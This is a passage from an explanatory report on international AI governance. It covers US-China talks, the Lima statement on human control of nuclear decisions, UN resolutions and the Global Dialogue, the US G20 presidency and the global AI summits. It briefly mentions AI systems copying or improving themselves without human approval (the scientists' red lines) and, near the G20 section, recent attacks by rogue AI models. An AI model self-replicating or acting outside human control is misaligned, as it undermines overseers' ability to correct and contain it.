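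The objection is still partly right. The declaration sets a lower standard than most treaty proposals, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. If governments came to see its ten measures as the most anyone could reasonably ask, the case for a ban would weaken. A voluntary text is also easy to drop, as Washington has shown. But a treaty negotiated without the United States and Russia would not bind either country unless it later joined.

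Supporters of a treaty have one way around the veto, the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in one of its committees to negotiate an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insists the route to binding rules in Geneva is "still open".

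## The first US-China government talks on AI, 2024

China did not endorse the US declaration on military AI, so Washington needed another way to raise the subject with Beijing. American and Chinese experts had already been discussing it unofficially for about five years.

### The unofficial groundwork

Since about 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run Track 2 talks on AI in national security. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, credit the series with producing a glossary of AI terms, which the hosts publish in instalments so that future negotiators can share definitions.

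In May 2024, the week the two governments first met on AI, American and Chinese experts also met unofficially in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes them as influential people with close ties to their governments. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. According to the Institute for China-America Studies, or ICAS (2024), he said the Americans had taken a while to understand that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. In 2018 China had told UN negotiators that it counted only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are running. If the two governments had agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without noticing this difference, Washington might have accused Beijing of cheating when Beijing believed it was complying.

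Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted eight US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, according to Camp and Bachman. The count includes Track 1.5 talks, which officials attend alongside outside experts. Only two of the eight focused on the safety and governance of the most advanced AI. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few were engineers or company staff.

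Most of the evidence that these unofficial talks matter comes from people who run them, take part in them or want more of them. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one such dialogue for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva, AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) that the two countries share an anxiety about AI's effect on national security. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and recommend that Sandia help to run future talks. The talks probably have some influence, because the participants have ties to their governments. But neither government mentioned the unofficial talks in its accounts of the official meetings in 2024, so outsiders cannot trace any particular decision to them.

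The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, to discuss extreme risks from AI. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, counts the series among the existing points of contact between the United States and China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists published a list of red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The list showed that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on specific dangers. It did not bind any government, and neither delegation reported raising it when US and Chinese officials met two months later.

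### From Woodside to Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks as one of several areas for cooperation. It also records Xi's complaint that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's legitimate interests. Neither account identifies who proposed the talks.

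The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable", since the leaders had not settled the form or substance of the talks. They had also agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts and to cooperate against fentanyl. Both moved faster than the AI meeting, which took six months to arrange. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that the countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December.

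By then the two governments were describing different agendas. The White House announced talks on AI risk and safety. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left room for China to complain about chips. An American official said Washington would discuss its technology protection policies but that they were "not up for negotiation" (South China Morning Post, 2024). American officials expected no agreement and wanted an exchange of views on the technical risks, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024).

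The Japan Times (2024) reported that the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with about nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra, responsible for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Their counterpart was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a Geopolitechs (2024) translation of the Chinese readout. The US Commerce Department and several Chinese bodies that regulate or fund AI also took part. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, although the officials stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer.

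The legal scholar Karman Lucero argues in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that Washington chose technology specialists to lead its delegation because it wanted to discuss particular dangers. In his view, Beijing chose a specialist in relations with the United States because it saw the talks as mainly about that relationship and only secondarily about AI.

### Two accounts of one meeting

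The meeting produced no joint statement. The White House gave its account in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and CGTN carried the Chinese account in English in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and economic development |
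| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| How to agree on rules | Build global consensus, with no forum named | Write a global framework, with the UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

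These accounts do not contradict each other, but the White House statement left out China's objection to export controls, and the official Chinese summary left out Washington's accusation that China had misused AI. Newsday noted that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. She probably meant military and security uses, since an American official had complained before the meeting that China was rapidly deploying AI for these purposes in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

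The disagreement over export controls was more serious than the difference in emphasis. The Americans wanted to discuss AI risks separately from the controls, and the Chinese refused. Lucero reports that many Chinese experts considered the American approach disingenuous, or a way to lock China into second place. To them the risks of AI seemed distant, whereas the controls were already harming Chinese companies. Critics of US leadership argue that a country's lead in AI undermines its offer of dialogue in this way. But Washington had a reason not to trade the controls for talks. It had introduced them to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, and a promise to talk about safety would not have achieved that.

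The American delegation also had few other concessions to offer. Lucero notes that the White House probably lacked the legal authority to regulate private companies' use of AI, so Chhabra and Center could hardly have offered to restrain American laboratories in return for Chinese restraint. They could speak with more authority about what the US government itself did, including how it controlled nuclear weapons.

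### Why the delegations did not meet again

A second meeting seemed likely in late August 2024, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat. Afterwards China announced that another round of AI talks would take place "at an appropriate time", according to The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. The delegations had not met again when Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

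Neither government appears to have given a public reason for the lack of a second meeting, but the circumstances suggest several. The first meeting had taken six months to arrange, and fewer than five remained, with a presidential election in the middle. The dispute over chips was no closer to being resolved, so a second meeting would probably have repeated the first. Beijing also had little reason to bargain with an administration that might soon be gone. Before the election, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) had warned that Donald Trump might suspend the talks if he won. The presidents themselves also met in November and dealt with the one subject that was ready for agreement.

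The Biden administration tightened its chip controls again in early December, about two weeks after that meeting. In April 2025 Camp and Bachman wrote that the new administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. A new dialogue began only in 2026.

### What the presidents said in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. China's foreign ministry said the meeting took place "upon request", which implies that Biden had asked for it. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese ministry's English account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words, except that the presidents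 "stressed" the need.

The sentence does not mention AI, although both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI. The White House added that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's main readout omitted this, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson included it a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

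Later descriptions often overstate what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. Werbach writes that they "signed an agreement" that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, and Camp and Bachman write that they agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Neither government published a signed text. Each included a matching sentence in its own summary of the meeting, and that sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

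The principle China accepted in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that inform it or carry it out. An AI system could study radar and satellite data and warn a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. If the president then ordered a counterattack, a human would have made the decision, even though it rested entirely on the machine's report. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022, to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. The document China rejected at the Seoul summit, two months before Lima, used almost the same words. When a reporter asked Sullivan why Beijing's position had changed, he said that was a question for the Chinese, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

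The governments also had no way to check compliance. They did not define human control, set up inspections or agree to report to each other. Inspection would raise the same problem as in 1946, because a rival that saw how a nuclear command system works could attack it more easily. Software can also change after an inspector has left.

The lack of checks helps to explain why the two countries could agree. The statement did not require either of them to give up a weapon, a chip or a research programme. Political leaders have an interest in keeping the decision to start a nuclear war for themselves, and both countries would suffer if a machine made that decision in error. The statement also did not limit the size of either arsenal, so China could endorse human control while it kept expanding its own. In 2024, RSIS cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads, up from 350 three years earlier,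 against 3,708 in the American stockpile. Sullivan distinguished the statement from arms control, which he described as being about how many weapons countries have and where they put them.

The Lima meeting changed China's public position, since China had not made this statement before, but it is much harder to find a change in what either country does. Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk that anyone would hand over nuclear weapons to AI, so the presidents were ruling out something neither was about to do.

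The United States made its own commitment to human control in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China accepted a weaker version six months later. This looks like leadership by example, but Washington gave up very little because human control was already its policy. The Lima agreement is not evidence of whether Beijing would also follow if the United States gave up something valuable first.

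### Lip service, or a place to start

Lucero wrote after Geneva that both countries would continue to pay "lip service" to dialogue despite their rivalry, partly because they wanted the rest of the world to see them talking. On this view, such meetings let governments look responsible while they compete. The events of 2024 partly support this. The two governments repeated their established positions in Geneva, promised a second meeting that did not happen, and issued a statement in Lima that required no visible change from either.

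Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He argued that the greater long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on basically anything in either field. RSIS likewise valued the Geneva talks as a precedent, because later talks could reduce the risk of miscommunication. A limited agreement can build trust if each government sees the other keep its word and then risks a little more. This is difficult with the Lima statement because neither government can see whether the other is complying. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was also modest, but each government could test it by using it.

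The other promises made at Woodside are a better comparison. By the Lima meeting, China had placed controls on 55 dangerous synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals, closed online platforms that sold precursors, and made arrests. Military contacts had resumed at several levels. The same two presidents had begun all three efforts on the same day, so general distrust cannot by itself explain why the AI effort produced only words. Washington had specific requests on fentanyl that Beijing could meet without weakening itself. On AI, Washington's only comparably concrete request was the nuclear principle, and Beijing most wanted an end to the chip controls, which Washington would not discuss giving up.

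Talks can also be useful without an agreement. According to The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks*, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argues that talks show Washington where China is heading with AI and where it is vulnerable. That gives the United States a reason to attend, but it is a poor argument for trust, since a Chinese official who heard it might reveal less.

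The lip-service view fits the conduct of 2024 better, but the Lima statement did give later negotiators a sentence that both presidents had accepted, and obvious questions to ask about it, such as whether human control extends to the systems that warn of an attack. Camp and Bachman proposed an official dialogue on military AI that would build on Lima. Trust had little chance to develop without such a dialogue, and Sullivan had acknowledged the problem in Lima. When asked whether the next administration would carry out the presidents' agreement, he said he had received no assurances of any kind.

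## The United States at the United Nations and the G20, 2024 to 2026

Two months before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, the United States proposed a resolution on AI at the United Nations, and all 193 members accepted it. Eighteen months later, an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI. In 2026 the United States chaired the G20, a group of large economies, and used the position to win support for light regulation of AI.

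### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, on 21 March 2024. American officials said they had negotiated for about three months and taken comments from some 120 countries. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, named Britain and Sweden but also Uzbekistan and Zambia among its first sponsors. Lederer reported for the Associated Press that 123 countries had co-sponsored it by the day of adoption. China was one of them, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

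The Assembly passed the resolution by consensus, meaning no government asked for a vote. Joining a consensus commits a government to very little. Co-sponsoring goes further, because the government puts its name to the text.

The resolution covered only civilian AI. It encouraged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and to help poorer countries gain access to them. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that it also asked governments to respect human rights from the design of a system to its use. It created no legal duties and no body to follow it up. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the members had chosen "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us", and called the resolution "just the first step".

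The words "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appear in the title of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed the previous October. As with the declaration on military AI, Washington was offering an international version of its own policy. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the UN still uses the phrase. In September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres listed "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" first among the goals of a new UN forum that the United States opposed. Judged by how much American wording remained, the first draft gave Washington lasting influence over the UN's vocabulary.

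China followed with its own resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. It dealt with capacity-building, meaning help with training, computing power and institutions so that developing countries can build, use and govern AI. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing could cite against American export controls on chips. The United States supported it anyway, and China had earlier put its name to an American text on human rights.

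The American and Chinese resolutions were both voluntary, so neither government gave up anything it valued, and both wanted the goodwill of developing countries. The two governments did not coordinate, but their dialogue was friendlier than the Geneva talks in May 2024. China also followed up on its resolution. In December 2024, it and Zambia, one of the first sponsors of the American resolution, launched a UN Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity-building.

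### How the UN created the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had appointed recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. World leaders committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact, while Biden was president. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus in August 2025.

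The resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss AI safety, the needs of developing countries and how national rules fit together. The Panel has 40 expert members who assess the evidence and report to the Dialogue. Neither body can make rules, and the resolution left military AI to other forums.

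By then Trump had been in office for seven months. His administration could have forced a vote on the resolution, but it let the text pass and objected a month later. On 24 September 2025 South Korea's president chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the General Assembly held the first gathering of the Global Dialogue the next day. The United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

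CSIS found that only the United States pushed back during that week's debates. The American resolution had passed by consensus the previous year, but the administration had begun to reverse course earlier in 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. In October the United States told the UN's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive". Kratsios repeated his rejection of such control in New Delhi in February 2026.

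### The American objections

Kratsios argues first that international rules slow innovation. AI cannot bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", he said in New Delhi, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration had complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas that conflict with American values.

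His government also fears that rivals will capture such bodies. The Action Plan warned of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence and listed countering it as a goal. On this view, a forum where every state has an equal seat favours the country that can rally the most states, and China has courted developing states for years. At the Security Council, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", an obvious reference to American export controls.

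The administration also doubted that the danger justified global rules. In the same speech Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". He proposed spreading American technology instead. If other countries build their own AI systems on American chips, models and standards, the United States sets the rules in practice without negotiating over them. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* adds that Washington wanted to work with like-minded countries and thought the UN was the wrong place to discuss AI.

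The argument about slower innovation is weak when applied to the Dialogue itself, which has no power over any company. It is stronger as a worry about where the Dialogue could lead, because the advisory body that proposed the Dialogue wanted it to work towards a multilateral framework. The argument about capture also has some support, since China prefers the UN and CSIS thinks it hopes to blunt American leadership there. But China did not control the process that followed. The co-chairs of the first full session came from El Salvador and Estonia, which the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets as an attempt to move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the scientific panel.

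The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which approves of Kratsios's speech, interprets it as telling the UN that the United States will lead the world in AI in perpetuity, which is more ambitious than a defence of sovereignty. That reading supports the critics who see American offers as a way to make the present ranking of countries permanent.

### What happened in Geneva

The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' attendance figures vary. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports their figure of more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries. Their written summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Both counts include most of the world's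 countries, but neither shows whether the United States sent a delegation.

The Dialogue's organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The governments' priorities are close to those in China's 2024 resolution. This does not show that China imposed them, since most UN members are developing countries with little computing power and would probably have chosen the same priorities anyway.

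Governments were divided over human rights, which the American resolution had put before every UN member. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements they submitted. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The co-chairs still listed the protection of human rights among the recurring themes.

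An active American delegation might have pressed harder for that language, as the Biden administration did in 2024, and people who regret the American absence often have that administration in mind. But the Trump administration would have sent the delegates, and it might not have pressed for the language. In his Security Council speech, Kratsios had listed social equity with existential risk among ideological fixations.

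The session ended with the co-chairs' summary, a non-binding record of the discussion. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the Dialogue itself had called for a new global system, which makes the summary sound like a joint decision. Estonia's Rein Tammsaar had hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945, but the session produced nothing comparable.

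The session was also weak on the dangers that most worry people who follow advanced AI. A week earlier the scientific panel had warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. The EJIL: Talk! article finds very little in the governments' statements about a forum that could stop AI development from threatening peace or security. It sees more promise in access to the technology, a recurring theme that suits the UN's work on development.

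Some of the evidence for the American view comes from the UN's own officials. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". She urged governments and companies to protect children from AI without waiting for all 193 to agree. Slow agreement is a reason to act outside the UN as well, as Baerbock recommended, but the administration went further and rejected the UN effort itself.

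### How a host shapes the result

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no treaty, permanent staff or power to compel anyone, and its presidency passes to a different member each year. The country holding the presidency therefore has unusual influence. It chooses the subjects, sends the invitations and writes the first drafts. The United States did all three after it took over on 1 December 2025.

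The G20 host's choice of subjects determines which officials meet and what they prepare. Brazil ran 22 working groups during its 2024 presidency. The United States ran four, on growth and deregulation, energy, innovation and trade, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI went to the innovation group, which focused mainly on adoption and skills. Governments that wanted to discuss AI and inequality had no working group in which to do so.

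Because the G20 works by consensus, the host can make the group easier to lead by leaving out a likely opponent. The administration announced that South Africa's government would not be invited to any G20 meeting that year, and it invited Poland as a guest, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. South Africa had just chaired the G20 and had backed a much more interventionist approach to AI.

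When the host writes the first draft, other governments spend their effort removing or softening its words. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, quotes two unnamed delegates who said the United States had pressed to remove poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the leaders' declaration. The White House and the State Department did not immediately respond to his questions. Anonymous complaints are partial evidence, but these match the agenda Washington had announced.

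### The North Carolina meeting

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 to discuss innovation. Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the meeting. Before it began, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that this demand was about who may write rules rather than what the rules should be. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

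The G20 ministers adopted the American proposal and published it as *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the principles, governments should first apply their existing rules for each sector, such as medicine or finance, and write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle. When they consider a rule, they should also consider what would be lost by adopting a technology late or not at all. The principles are non-binding, and the ministers agreed that each country should apply them flexibly.

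Washington's first draft shaped the text that the G20 ministers adopted. Kratsios's prepared remarks, which Reuters saw and GDN Online reported, called for countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", and the ministers agreed to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations". American officials lost or gave up one point. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, describes the principles as urging countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the adopted text has no such clause. It asks members to preserve their national sovereignty over the subject "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". That phrase leaves room for the UN Dialogue and was probably a concession to governments that support it.

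Canada got less. Ministers mentioned public trust, but as a way to speed adoption, for example through programmes that teach digital skills. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the principles. The United States had asked the world for safe, secure and trustworthy AI in 2024, but in 2026 it asked the G20 only for secure and trustworthy technology.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Lutnick calling the result "a historic moment of unity". Every member present agreed, including China and Russia, but the statement was a modest achievement. South Africa was not invited, and the principles were issued in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The text covers emerging technologies in general and does not mention AI by name. A government could endorse it without changing any laws. The European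 Union did not have to weaken its AI Act, and China could welcome a passage on sovereignty that protects its own system of control. Members attend G20 meetings whichever country is in the chair, so their attendance is weak evidence of American influence.

In the longer statement that the G20 ministers issued the same day, they affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models serve them best, and promised to tackle unnecessary requirements to store data locally. Both positions suit the companies that already sell AI around the world, most of which are American. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk took part. Huang told reporters that governments should "not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". Outlook Business' *The US has urged G20 nations to avoid introducing new AI regulations* cites Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, who sees an added motive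 in keeping other countries within the American technology ecosystem.

Some of those countries had reason to worry about that ecosystem, because in June the United States had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cutting off European allies as well as rivals. None of the statement's six chapters covers attacks by rogue AI models, although Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said after the meeting that recent attacks of this kind would require governments to coordinate closely.

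### The road to Miami

The American hosts planned to ask the G20's leaders to formally adopt the Carolina Principles at the summit Trump is to host on 14 and 15 December 2026 at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. In early December members still disagreed about the leaders' declaration, mostly over trade and apparently not over AI. Осколкова (2026), in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, reports for a Russian news agency that Washington wanted to revise world trade rules to legitimise its tariffs, that other members objected, and that negotiators had scheduled a last round for 11 and 12 December.

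G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October and could not agree on a joint text, so the United States published a statement in its own name, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, a Rio Times article produced by an automated newsroom. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, blamed the difficulty of finding a common position among countries on opposite sides of a war. A host can keep subjects off the agenda but cannot make governments agree on the rest. Light regulation of technology was easy to agree on because few members had to give anything up.

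### The argument over empty chairs

When a government stays away from a negotiation, the others write the text without it. In November 2025, a year before the Miami summit, Trump boycotted the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg over claims that South Africa persecutes its white minority. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reports that envoys drafted the declaration without the Americans and kept language on climate change that Washington disliked. A White House official called the process "shameful", and the South African president's spokesperson replied that the text "can't be renegotiated".

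The Johannesburg declaration called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI systems and aligned itself with UN texts, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact at the meeting, with human oversight and safety built in from the design stage, Deccan Herald reported. The Atlantic Council article warned that others would step in if Washington withdrew from such discussions.

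They did, and it did the United States very little harm. Ten months later many of the same governments signed the Carolina Principles, and the Chapel Hill statement credits the G20's earlier work on AI without naming Johannesburg. The presidency had simply rotated to Washington. When it rotates again, the next host can drop the Carolina language as easily as the Americans dropped South Africa's.

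The UN is a harder case because the United States will not gain control of the Dialogue through rotation. The four main texts show how the two powers have behaved.

| Text | Who led the drafting | How the United States treated it | How China treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Supported it | Proposed it |
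| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica | Let it pass, then rejected global governance and missed the launch | Supported it |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | United States | Proposed them | Endorsed them |

China accepted all four texts, including two that Washington wrote, and gained a reputation for taking part while giving up almost nothing. CSIS argues that the American withdrawal leaves a vacuum which China appears ready to fill, and the table fits that view. But China did not necessarily shape the texts it accepted. Two middle-sized countries led the negotiations on the third resolution, and China's delegates in Geneva did not get a global framework either.

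CSIS also concedes that the Dialogue matters less in the near term without the country that leads in the technology. Defenders of the administration can argue from this that if nothing important can happen without the United States, Washington loses little by staying away and can return when a serious proposal appears. That is reasonable as long as the forum produces only summaries. It becomes a bad choice if an emergency forces governments to write rules quickly, because they would probably start from existing texts and networks of officials. Axios (2025) raised this risk, noting that the United States might not be party to any agreement on how to respond to a future AI disaster.

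The administration's conduct at the G20 weakens its case for ignoring the UN. Stan notes that national governments cite G20 language when they act at home, even though it is not binding. American officials evidently believed this, since Lutnick described an "enormous amount of work" to win agreement on non-binding principles. If voluntary wording is worth that effort in North Carolina, it is worth some effort at the UN in Geneva, where many more governments took part. The best reply is that the United States, as host, controls the draft at the G20 but not at the UN. That is a good reason to prefer the G20, but it does not explain why the administration left the UN draft entirely to others.

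The United States could attend the Dialogue without accepting global governance, because the Dialogue has no authority that an American delegate would have to recognise. The administration could also make its case for national sovereignty to an audience that, judging by the debate on resolution 79/325, includes many who also care about sovereignty. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

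## AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the four AI summits held since 2023. American officials attended, but the United States has not hosted one, even though it chaired the G20 in 2026. Its own initiative was a network of government institutes that test AI models. The United States launched the network in 2024, and Britain now coordinates it.

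### Four summits and who signed

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, although some members of his own party objected. The United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI, six months before American and Chinese officials first met on the subject in Geneva. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and warns that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether by design or by accident.

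The declaration was not binding, but the summit had more lasting results. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister listed an international report on the state of AI science, which Yoshua Bengio would lead, and the world's first AI safety institute. The British government had also pressed the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The United States was an active guest and announced its own safety institute there.

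South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the consensus narrowed. The leaders of the United States, nine of its allies and close partners, and the European Union signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from a wider group issued a statement the next day. Chinese officials took part in that session but did not sign the statement. The Chinese company Zhipu AI joined 15 others in promising to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models.

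The Paris summit took place in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. France, with India as co-chair, widened the agenda from safety to jobs, culture and energy use. Vice President Vance warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said that the United States led in AI and that "our administration plans to keep it that way". Knight counted 20 uses of the word "America" in the speech and one of "collaboration". She also reports that Washington barred important members of its AI policy staff from attending, including one who had planned a panel there, and that the officials who did go held few bilateral meetings.

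About 60 governments, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text was too vague on global governance and had too little on national security. Britain had started the summits fifteen months earlier, so American hostility to regulation cannot fully explain the split. Some governments that cared about safety thought the French text had too little about it.

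India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers expected a declaration on the Friday, but it appeared late on Saturday with both American and Chinese support, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The other endorsers included Britain, Iran and Russia, MeriTalk reports. Fortune counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the European Union, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives 91 countries and organisations. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference.

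| Summit | Host | Who endorsed the joint text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | South Korea and Britain | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 governments | Did not sign | Signed |
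| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 88 countries and organisations, 91 in a later count | Signed | Signed |

### What a host without a leading AI industry can do

The United States and China took part in all four summits, so a government does not have to lead in AI to bring them together. Both endorsed the texts from the British and Indian summits, though no text from Seoul or Paris had the endorsement of both. China had also signed the text from the Dutch summit on military AI, but it did not sign the American declaration. China has accepted some American texts at the UN and the G20, but it could go to Bletchley without appearing to accept American leadership, and Sunak could invite it without having to defend chip controls of his own.

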